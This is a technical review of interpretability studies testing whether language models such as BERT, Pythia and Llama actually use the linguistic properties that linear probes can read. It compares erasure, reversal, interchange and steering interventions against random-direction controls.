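Erasing fine-grained part of speech, which distinguishes 45 categories such as singular and plural nouns, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. The erasure removed 585 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, so much of the damage came from losing dimensions. The result for coarse part of speech, with 12 categories, is more convincing evidence that BERT uses the property. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than 5. Restoring the true label brought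 accuracy back to the level expected with labels and no erasure. Erasing dependency labels left BERT with only 30 dimensions, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage.

The original fine-grained result has not held up well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment, and the loop needed 765 directions. Removing them cut accuracy to 14.6%, but removing random directions cut it further, to 4.9%, so by Elazar and colleagues' rule there was no evidence of use. Mean projection, a gentler method, removes one direction per label, taken from the difference between that label's average vector and the average of the rest. With 45 directions removed, accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for random directions. BERT therefore probably does use fine-grained part of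 speech, but depends on it much less than the original figures suggest.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from erasing it (p = 0.871), but they compared only six properties. With so few, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could not have detected a moderate one. The erasures also removed very different numbers of directions. The phrase boundary result is stronger evidence that a probe can accurately predict a property the model doesn't use, because the probe clearly found the boundaries but erasing them clearly had no effect.

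### When BERT has to guess the word

A second version of the experiment masked each word, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy from about 57% to 33.3%, while erasing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. After part of speech was erased, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as *the*, and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT replaced *and* with *rotate* in one sentence and *of* with *say* in another. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. Losing information at random would not be expected to make BERT confuse grammatical categories in this way.

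The true-label control is less useful here because the label gives BERT the part of speech of a word it cannot see. Adding the label back raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%, and a gain this large could hide other damage.

With masking, erasing phrase starts at the last layer lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for erasing random directions. In earlier layers, erasing phrase starts had the largest effect in layers 5 and 7, although the loss was still small, and erasing phrase ends had the largest effect in layer 6. These results fit Elazar and colleagues' earlier suspicion that BERT processes phrase boundaries before the last layer. The unmasked experiment therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries altogether.

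### Grammatical number, layer by layer

Predicting a word draws on many properties, so it is hard to say how much removing any one of them should hurt the prediction. Lasri and colleagues avoided this problem by studying grammatical number in subject-verb agreement, a task a model cannot solve without number information. They probed for number and erased it at every layer of BERT, at both the subject noun and the masked verb.

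The probe passed the sanity check almost everywhere. It was linear, and it extracted nearly all the information about the grammatical number of nouns and visible verbs at every layer, including layer 0. At the masked verb, the probe's score rose from zero at layer 0 to near the maximum in the middle layers. Based on these scores alone, BERT might be using the noun's number at any layer.

They then used iterative nullspace projection to erase number at one site at a time. The table gives the drop in agreement accuracy in percentage points:

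| Layer | Noun: directions removed | Noun: drop in accuracy | Masked verb: directions removed | Masked verb: drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 51 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 37 | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
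| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 1 point, except at layer 0, where the drop was 6 points at the noun and 3 at the masked verb. The 4-point drop at the masked verb in layer 0 therefore means very little, as expected at a site with no information about grammatical number.

Erasing number from the noun seriously damaged agreement up to layer 6 and did no damage from layer 9 on. Erasing it from the masked verb did almost no damage before layer 9 and up to 33 points of damage after it. So BERT uses the encoding in the noun's vector in the early layers and the one in the masked verb's vector in the late layers, and Lasri and colleagues call both encodings functional. They also checked how well a probe could still read number at the masked verb after each erasure, and found that agreement suffered where the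 later layers failed to recover the lost information.

The agreement result is one of the cleaner demonstrations of use because the erasures removed at most 70 of 768 directions, far fewer than most of Elazar and colleagues' did, and the random controls had almost no effect. It doesn't show that BERT depends entirely on the noun, since most answers presumably stayed correct even in the first layers, after a drop of about 30 points. Determiners such as *this* and *these*, and other verbs in the sentence, can also reveal the subject's number.

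### Functional and spurious encodings

BERT encodes grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues compared the weights of probes trained on nouns with those of probes trained on visible verbs. The weights pointed in roughly opposite directions in the first six layers and were mostly at right angles in later layers. In the lowest layer, a probe trained on verbs systematically gave the wrong answer for nouns. As a possible explanation, the researchers point to words such as *hit*, which is singular as a noun and plural as a verb. The ending *-s* may also contribute, since it marks plural nouns and singular verbs.

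These comparisons show only what probes can read. To test what BERT uses, the researchers swapped the projections. Erasing the verbs' number directions from the noun's vector did not hurt agreement, and neither did erasing the nouns' directions from the masked verb's vector. The same projection could therefore lower BERT's agreement performance by about 30 points at one site and not at all at another. The swap also served as a further control, because a projection that simply damaged the network should have hurt agreement at both sites.

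A probe trained on nouns and verbs together gives the clearest example of a spurious encoding. It separated singular from plural almost perfectly for nouns, verbs and masked verbs. When Lasri and colleagues erased the directions it had learned, agreement suffered at the noun, but there was little effect at the masked verb. The probe's accuracy was therefore not enough to show that BERT used a single, general encoding of number, because at the masked verb the probe could read number from directions that BERT hardly needed to choose the verb.

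*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to divide the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, into features, and then altered those features. Only some of the number-related features of plural nouns affected the verb. Removing these from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, but the corresponding features for singular nouns had a weaker effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, and they got similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. A probe's accuracy could not reveal this asymmetry, because a probe only has to separate singular from plural, whichever of them the model marks.

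### Why an erasure can be harmless

In Lasri and colleagues' results, a probe can read number in two regions where erasing it barely hurts the model's performance. These are the noun in layers 9 to 12 and the masked verb in the layers before 9, and they probably have different explanations.

By layers 9 to 12, BERT has most likely finished using the number information in the noun's vector to choose the verb. This is certain at layer 12, where the choice depends only on the masked verb's own vector, even if a probe can accurately predict number from the noun's vector. The noun's vector may still matter for other predictions, such as reproducing the noun itself. In layers 9 to 11, later blocks could still use the noun's number information, but the erasure shows that it isn't needed to choose the verb.

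The masked verb in the middle layers is a different case, since BERT clearly relies on number information at that position a few layers later. If a researcher erases it at layer 5, later attention blocks can copy it from the noun again, where erasing it at the same layer still causes a 29-point drop.

By layer 8, the noun is no longer an essential source of number information either. Erasing number at the noun lowers performance by 4 points, and erasing it at the masked verb has no effect. BERT solves the task, so the layer as a whole must still contain the information. Other words must carry some of it, or the noun and verb positions must each be able to supply it when the other is erased.

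Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to test how a noun's number reaches the masked verb. Preventing the verb from attending to the noun reduced agreement accuracy by about 10 points, and blocking only layers 6 to 10 had nearly the same effect. When they prevented every word from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect, so the transfer does not depend on any one layer.

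A follow-up study supports both explanations. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, also used iterative nullspace projection to find number directions in BERT, but they reversed the number instead of just erasing it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b^{(j)}$$

Here $b^{(1)}$ to $b^{(k)}$ are the number directions, and $\lambda_j$ is the position of the vector $h$ along the $j$-th direction. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary erasure, and $\alpha = 2$ gives the mirror image. Most of the reported results use $\alpha = 5$ and eight directions. If the reversal works, BERT should consistently choose the wrong verb from *is* and *are* rather than choose at random.

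At layer 8, reversing number in every word's vector cut BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, while reversing it only at the subject cut accuracy to 57.5%. By this layer, the information is therefore spread over several positions. How far it spreads depends on the sentence. In *The author that the teachers admire is happy*, only *author* shows that the subject is singular, and reversing number in that one vector in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, the verb *admires* is also singular. Reversing number at *author* had no effect in this sentence, and neither did reversing it at both *author* and *admires*.

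Erasing information at a single site can therefore be misleading. If Hao and Linzen had tested only sentences of the second kind, they might have concluded that BERT does not use its encoding of the subject's number, even though it does whenever no other word supplies the information.

In layers 10 to 12, reversing number at the subject no longer had any effect. When the researchers instead took directions from the masked verb's vectors and applied them at the verb's position, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. They concluded that in the upper layers, only the masked verb's position affects the choice of verb, which agrees with Lasri and colleagues' result for nouns.

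### Following an erasure through later layers

To measure whether later layers restore an erased property, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech at one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. With visible words, erasures in the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasures in the upper layers. With masked words, an erasure at the second layer was much harder to undo, and later probes reached only 33 to 42% accuracy.

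The recovery experiment shows that the property became readable again, but it doesn't show where the information came from. It may have come from other words or from the word's own vector. The vector of a visible word probably still identifies the word after the erasure, and because most words have a usual part of speech, the next layer could recover the property from the word's identity. A nonlinear trace of the property might also survive in the same vector.

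Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when later components compensate for damage to earlier ones. Layers also react to one another in an undamaged model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added to the residual stream, in five of the seven model families they studied. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. An erasure therefore withholds information from later layers and can also change what they compute, so its effect on the output includes their response.

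One remedy is to erase the property at every layer, so that no later layer can restore it. Iterative nullspace projection removes too many directions for this and would turn the model's output into gibberish. *LEACE* (2023) introduces an erasure method that removes fewer directions. For coarse part of speech, it lowered the rank of BERT's representations by 17, compared with 360 for iterative nullspace projection. When applied to one layer at a time, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11, as in Elazar and colleagues' experiment with visible words, although probes could extract part of speech well throughout the network.

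The study then erased part of speech from the input to every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to vectors that had already passed through the earlier ones. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model depends on part of speech somewhere, though it can't show at which layer. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because three of the four Pythia models ended up with a higher loss than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which suggests that the erasure removed more than part of speech.

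### Removing an encoding and reversing it

Newer models show the same change of position with depth. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for directions for grammatical number in six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Schiffman selected directions along which the activations vary and to which the choice of verb responds, rather than using a probe. In every model, a single late-layer direction at the last token before the verb was enough to control agreement. This was measured by AUC, the probability that the model leans more towards a plural verb after a plural subject than after a singular one. Removing the direction lowered the AUC to 0.25 or less, and reversing it lowered the AUC to 0.10 or less. Early layers had little influence at that position, as was the case at the masked verb in BERT.

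In Schiffman's second task, the model has to continue the sentence *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* with *Mary*. Schiffman found a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token that could carry the answer by itself. Reversing the activations in this subspace made all six models choose the wrong name, but removing it left their answers largely intact. Performance fell towards chance, to an AUC between 0.53 and 0.69, only when Schiffman removed subspaces at both the last token and the repeated name.

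The models use the encoding, since reversing it reverses their answer. Yet an amnesic test at the last token alone would have found almost no effect and might have led a researcher to call the encoding spurious. The models appear to use the encoding when it is present and another source when it is missing. A model can therefore rely on an encoding that it could also do without. Lasri and colleagues' erasures show that BERT can do without the encoding at the masked verb in the middle layers, but only an intervention that reverses the encoding there could show whether BERT uses it.

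## Whether a better probe score can tell used from unused information

Causal tests are laborious, and Schiffman's results show that even a careful test can miss an encoding the model uses. Researchers could skip these tests if a probe's score, such as the number of bits it extracts or the number of examples it needs, showed which encodings a model uses. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, but they compared only six properties, so they had little chance of finding one.

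No probe score can show with certainty whether a model uses a piece of information, because a score at layer 6 depends only on the first six layers, while use depends on the later ones. The score could still be a good guide in practice if training tends to make the information a model uses easier to extract than the information it ignores.

### Number in every word of a sentence

Lasri and colleagues intervened only at the subject and the verb, but the vectors of other words also contain the subject's number. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) asked whether BERT uses the information in those vectors too. They generated 6,000 sentences with the same structure, such as *This short boy definitely admires the firefighter*, about half of them with a plural subject. For each word at each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the subject's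 number, so the probe on *firefighter* had to predict whether *boy* was singular or plural.

Before the first layer, only the subject, its article *this* and the verb reveal the subject's number, because only their forms depend on it. After one layer, probes could also predict the number accurately from most of the other words, and in later layers from all of them.

To find out which of these encodings BERT uses, the researchers masked the verb and changed one word's vector at one layer, in two ways. One was an interchange intervention. They ran BERT on the same sentence with the opposite number, *These short boys definitely \_\_\_\_ the firefighter*, and saved the vector of, say, *firefighter* at the chosen layer. They then ran the original sentence and replaced the vector of *firefighter* with the saved one. This requires no probe, and it changes everything in the vector that depends on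 the subject's number, however BERT encodes it.

A reflection intervention does use the probe. The probe's decision boundary consists of the vectors for which singular and plural each get a probability of 50%, and the researchers replace the vector with its mirror image on the other side:

$$r' = r - 2\,\frac{\theta^\top r + b}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

The probe's total, $\theta^\top r + b$, changes sign but stays the same size. If the probe gave "singular" a probability of 90% before, it now gives "plural" 90%. The parts of $r$ at right angles to $\theta$ stay the same.

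If BERT uses the information, either change should make it predict a verb that disagrees with the subject. Hanna and colleagues therefore measured the total probability of present-tense verbs with the wrong number, which is close to zero without intervention.

Neither intervention had any effect at the adjective, the object or the object's article. Interchange at the adverb raised the probability of a wrong verb to only about 0.05, in two late layers. Interchange had a large effect at the subject in early layers and at the masked verb in later ones, which matches the results of Lasri and colleagues' erasures. Its effect at the article *this* was almost as large as at the subject and occurred in the same layers. BERT therefore seems to use the subject's number mainly at the subject and at words that agree with it.

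The results were similar for RoBERTa and for larger and smaller versions of both models. The smaller versions were distilled, meaning they had learned to imitate a larger model. Probes could still read number accurately from words in these smaller models where changing it had no effect, even though models of that size might be expected to have no room for information they don't use.

Hanna and colleagues then checked whether any of their probe scores could have predicted these results. Accuracy was high whether or not the word mattered. V-information followed accuracy closely because every probe predicts the same label, which makes the starting uncertainty the same for every word.

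Codelength did not distinguish the masked verb, where BERT relies on number, from the words that BERT did not use. It had seemed more promising because a model might keep the information it uses in a more accessible form. In early layers, codelength was shorter for the subject, its article and the visible verb, but the forms of these words already show the subject's number. The masked verb is a better test because the mask token itself contains no information about number.

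Reflection worked at the article and the masked verb, though less strongly than interchange. At the subject, interchange had a large effect and reflection had almost none. A researcher who had used only reflection might have concluded that BERT does not use the grammatical number encoded in the subject's own vector.

Hanna and colleagues suggest two explanations. BERT may encode number at the subject differently from the way the probe reads it. BERT's tokenizer also often splits the subject into several tokens, and the boundary between singular and plural may differ between them. Hao and Linzen's successful reversals at the subject, which used eight number directions instead of one and went beyond the mirror image, suggest a third explanation. BERT probably does use a linear encoding there, but a reflection across one probe's boundary changes too little of it.

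The null results at the other words are also limited, because Hanna and colleagues changed only one word at a time. Lasri and colleagues' attention experiments showed that most of the number information reaches the masked verb through other words. If several words each pass on a copy, changing one copy would have little effect. The sentences were also short, artificial and identical in structure, so the results may not hold for ordinary text.

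### Relative clauses, layer by layer

A probe's score also doesn't show which layers matter. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) studied sentences such as *The skater the officers love \_\_\_\_ happy*, where *the officers love* is a relative clause describing the skater. To choose between *is* and *are*, BERT has to recognise that the blank is outside this clause, so the verb should agree with *skater*, not *officers*. At every layer after the initial word vectors, linear probes could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause.

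The researchers used iterative nullspace projection to find eight directions for this property and then changed the vector at the blank. With $h_N$ for the part of the vector $h$ that lies outside all eight directions $b^{(j)}$, and $\lambda_j$ again for the position of $h$ along the $j$-th, the new vectors are

$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} |\lambda_j|\, b^{(j)}$$

All eight probes classify the blank as inside the clause with the plus sign and outside it with the minus sign. The main experiments use $\alpha = 4$. To keep grammatical number out of these directions, the researchers found them using only past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and plural.

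This intervention tests a more specific prediction than erasure does. If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, moving the blank inside the clause should make the verb agree with *officers*. In the 12-layer BERT, the intervention had this effect only in layers 5 to 8. The probability of the wrong verb started at about 8% and rose most at layer 7, by 14 points.

Moving the blank further outside the clause made little difference overall, because BERT usually preferred the right verb already. But where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, it lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points. The interventions had no significant effect when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Ten random subspaces did not reproduce the pattern.

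Probe accuracy exceeds 90% both at layer 7, where changing the encoding affects the verb, and at layer 2, where it does not. BERT may still use the encoding at layer 2, because later layers may recompute the boundary from the other words, just as they seem to restore grammatical number at the masked verb. Ravfogel and colleagues advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones because they use linear directions, while BERT's layers are nonlinear.

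### What a model learns to use in fine-tuning

Ease of extraction helps predict what information a model will use after fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model is trained further on examples of a new task. BERT fine-tuned on natural language inference tends to conclude that *the lawyer followed the judge* implies *the judge followed the lawyer*, because the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut is right for 90% of the training examples to which it applies. Yet probes can extract who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

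Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why a model would rely on a shortcut when a better property is extractable. Each of their datasets had a target property, which always determined the right answer, and a shortcut that usually accompanied it. The model's evidence against the shortcut came from examples in which the shortcut occurred without the target, and the researchers varied the share of these from 0 to 50%. They measured how easy the target was to extract, compared with the shortcut, by the ratio of codelengths:

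$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{L_{\text{shortcut}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

They first trained a small LSTM from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the shortcut even if just 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, the target's codelength was about a thousand times the shortcut's, and the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

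They then fine-tuned four pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of targets and shortcuts. In one pair, the target was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of contradicting examples with which the model performed almost perfectly. They also recorded its average F-score, a measure of classification performance, across all the shares. The table gives the rank correlations of both with relative extractability, and includes an LSTM with static word vectors for comparison:

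| Model | Evidence needed | Average F-score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with static vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The pretrained models needed less evidence the easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut. For some pairs in which the target was easier to extract, they did not use the shortcut even when it accompanied the target in every training example.

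These results concern what a model will learn to use, whereas Hanna and colleagues tested what BERT already uses. At the start of fine-tuning, nothing in the model connects either property to the new task. Training has to create that connection, and the model seems more likely to learn to use the property that takes less effort to extract. After training, the later layers' weights are fixed, and a property can be very easy to extract at a site where those layers don't use it. The object's article in Hanna and colleagues' sentences may well be such a site.

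The two studies also measured codelength differently. Hanna and colleagues trained probes on frozen representations, while Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model to detect each property. That training is very similar to the fine-tuning whose outcome they wanted to predict, so the strong correlations are less surprising than they would be for an ordinary probe.

They also did not show that ease of extraction causes a model to adopt a property. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the property easier to extract. For now, codelength can help a researcher guess which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. After fine-tuning, the researcher can check more directly by testing the model on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

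### Readability and causal effect in larger models

BERT is small by current standards, but several studies from 2026 find similar gaps in larger models. Most of these studies test causal effect by steering, or adding a direction to the model's activations to push its output a particular way.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) used the same directions for reading and steering. They studied hierarchies of concepts, such as Tokyo, Japan and Eastern Asia, and computed a direction for each parent concept. Reading accuracy is how often the correct parent's direction best matches the child's vector. To test steering, they might subtract the direction for "part of France" from the vector of *Paris* at every layer and add the direction for "part of Germany". The test succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability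 than France.

These are the results for the smallest and the largest of their four models:

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: steering success (%) | Qwen3 14B: accuracy (%) | Qwen3 14B: steering success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76 | 63 | 76 | 55 |
| Research topics | 69 | 14 | 58 | 12 |
| People | 92 | 69 | 85 | 25 |
| Organisations | 96 | 75 | 90 | 46 |
| Organisms | 90 | 65 | 80 | 12 |

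For organisms, accuracy is only 10 points lower in Qwen than in Llama, but steering succeeds 12% of the time in Qwen and 65% in Llama. Over all 20 combinations of model and domain, accuracy and steering success have a correlation of 0.62, but most of it comes from research topics, where both are low in every model. Without that domain, the correlation is 0.14.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B with the learned directions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random directions of the same length, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the successes. Directions learned in one domain often identified the right parents in another, but steering with them worked much less well there.

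Qwen may still use information about the parent despite its low steering scores. Sakata and colleagues kept only the items for which the models could already pick the correct parent from several options, so Qwen must have that information somewhere, perhaps along directions that their method did not find.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. By step 1,000, linear probes predicted each task's target variable with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at the site where the probe was trained, and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of random directions of the same length.

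In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Of the other five, steering made the correct answer less likely in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and more likely in the fifth. About two of 48 comparisons would fall outside this range by chance.

For the early checkpoints, the models' own answers are better evidence of non-use than the steering results. The 12-billion-parameter model's answers initially had an AUC of 0.52, barely above chance, so it could hardly have been using the variable to answer correctly. By the last checkpoint, the AUC had risen to 0.91, so information about the correct answer was clearly reaching the output, yet steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect. This null result shows only that adding one direction at one site did not change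 what the model was using, not that the model lacked or ignored the information.

The test was also insensitive in the two largest models, where the noise floors were 0.029 and 0.033, about twice the largest effect Xun measured in any model (0.016). Stronger pushes along the probe's direction did not help, but Xun tried no other kind of intervention.

Wang and colleagues found a similar delay for subject-verb agreement in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The accuracy of a probe for the verb's number rose fastest around training step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400.

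Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found mismatches of both kinds. They tested whether multimodal models, which learn from images as well as text, use image-related representations even for questions that contain only text. In each model, they took the difference between the average text and average image representations, and removed this direction while the model answered.

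In Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on questions about following instructions for moving on a grid and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. The direction accounted for only about 0.14% of the variation in the model's activations, so an encoding that explains little of the variation can still have a large effect on accuracy.

The opposite happened in BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and for generating images. A probe along the direction for the understanding pathway was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did not hurt performance on spatial questions more than on logical ones. Removing more directions hurt performance on both, especially on logical questions. The researchers could not find a set of directions in this pathway that affected only spatial reasoning.

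Such a null result can be misleading, as a larger Chameleon model with 30 billion parameters shows. Removing its image-text direction had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. The researchers had estimated this direction from the model's embedding table and from synthetic sequences. They then estimated it again from real images that the model processed normally. Removing the new direction from the middle layers reduced performance on spatial questions by 33 points more than on logical ones. The model had been using the information, but the first test missed this because it removed the wrong direction.

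### Why steering along a probe's direction can fail

Steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the probe is accurate and the model uses the property. A probe's weights have to separate two classes, and they may do so partly by cancelling out unrelated variation. Suppose that $y$ is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, that $n$ is an unrelated quantity that varies around zero from noun to noun, and that the representation is

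$$r = (y + 3n,\; n)$$

The best linear probe has the weights $(1, -3)$, since $(y + 3n) - 3n = y$. On average, however, singular and plural nouns differ only in the first entry. If a later layer reads this entry, moving the vector one unit along it changes what the layer reads by 1. Moving the vector one unit along the probe's direction changes it by only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and most of the movement is in the second entry, which on its own says nothing about number. (A later layer that did the same subtraction as the probe would respond more strongly to the probe's direction, so the result depends on the model.)

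Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these two kinds of direction, and a range of directions between them, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average representations of the two classes, and $\Sigma$ describes how representations vary within each class. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects for this variation, as the probe in the example does. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction is the difference between the averages. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the strength of each push so that all directions had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text.

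For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was never the one that steered best. Directions closer to the difference between the averages steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from this formula, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes trained in the usual way.

The difference can be large. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions about format. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 for steering, while the average of four separate probes scored 0.530. But steering along a readable direction does sometimes work. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering along a direction that predicts whether the model's answer is correct had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared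 with −0.8 for a random direction.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the effect of steering varies so much. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the words associated with it. For a small push $v$, the change in this probability is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\text{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)$$

$Jv$ is the resulting change in the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, and $r_c$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The subscript $p$ means that each word counts in proportion to its current probability. $\sigma_p(Jv)$ measures how strongly the output responds to the push, whatever the concept. $\sigma_p(r_c)$ is small if the concept's words are almost impossible in the context or almost certain already. The correlation is positive if the push favours those words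 and negative if it suppresses them.

Steering fails if any of these three quantities is close to zero, and a probe's score measures none of them. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions at a time, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions changed with context, so steering along a given direction may have no effect in one sentence but work in another.

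Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only directions to which the output is sensitive. Median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. Choosing between probes by accuracy would therefore have favored the one with less influence on the output.

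## What a causal test must achieve before it can settle use

Probe scores cannot replace interventions, but interventions can mislead too. A drop in performance is evidence that a model relies on a property only if the intervention changed the model's encoding of that property and left other information unchanged. The absence of a drop counts against reliance only if the intervention removed the information about the property. In both cases, the later layers must also process the altered vector as they normally would, because a model's response to a vector it would never produce may have little to do with how it handles ordinary text.

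### Training a new probe after the intervention

Researchers often test whether a model uses a property by projecting a single probe's direction out of a representation and measuring the effect on the model's answers. *Refit the Probe* adds a check before that measurement by training a new probe on the altered vectors. The study used 60 small networks of five types, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture. Each had learned one of three tasks, including tracking how deeply brackets are nested and tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones (its parity).

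In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's, so the intervention had disabled the original probe without removing the property. For example, accuracy stayed at 1.000 in a transformer trained on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba network trained on parity.

A small example shows why this makes the effect on the model hard to interpret. Suppose a network writes a property $y$, which is 1 or −1, into both entries of a vector, and the probe uses only the first entry. Projecting out the probe's direction gives

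$$h = (y,\, y) \;\longrightarrow\; h' = (0,\, y)$$

The old probe now fails, and a new one reads $y$ from the second entry. If the later layers read the first entry, the model's performance collapses even though the property is still there. If they read the second, nothing happens, even though the model may rely on the property completely. (A probe that weighted both entries equally would have removed both copies at once, so the outcome depends on which of several equally accurate probes the training happens to find.)

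Both patterns occurred in the small networks. Deleting one direction removed close to a third of the accuracy on brackets, but less than 5% on parity and on the third task, combining permutations. Erasing the whole linear subspace with iterative nullspace projection removed between 78% and 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy on parity and permutations in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%.

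The study also fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity and found similar results. Erasing the subspace lowered above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. Deleting only the probe's direction had lowered it by 0.02% in Mamba. That direction carried no more of the variation in the activations than a random one, so deleting it hardly changed the vectors.

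The erasures in the pretrained models were mostly incomplete. The probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the procedure reached its limit of 256 directions. Incomplete erasure matters less when performance drops a lot than when it drops a little, since removing part of an encoding can be enough to show that the model needs it. On brackets, the erasures in the small networks removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size also did a lot of damage. The study therefore compared probe-based and random removal at 32 dimensions, where the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy without the probe's directions and 4% without random ones.

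### When the new probe finds nothing

A new probe that performs at chance is another null result, with the same limits as any other from that probe family. In one of the small Mamba networks, erasing 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved the task well.

The erasure was applied at the last of four layers, and the rest of the network still used the altered vectors to give the right answers. The vectors must therefore still have contained the parity in a form the linear probe could not read. If a task requires a property and the intervention covers every path to the output, unchanged performance means that the erasure was incomplete, not that the model ignores the property.

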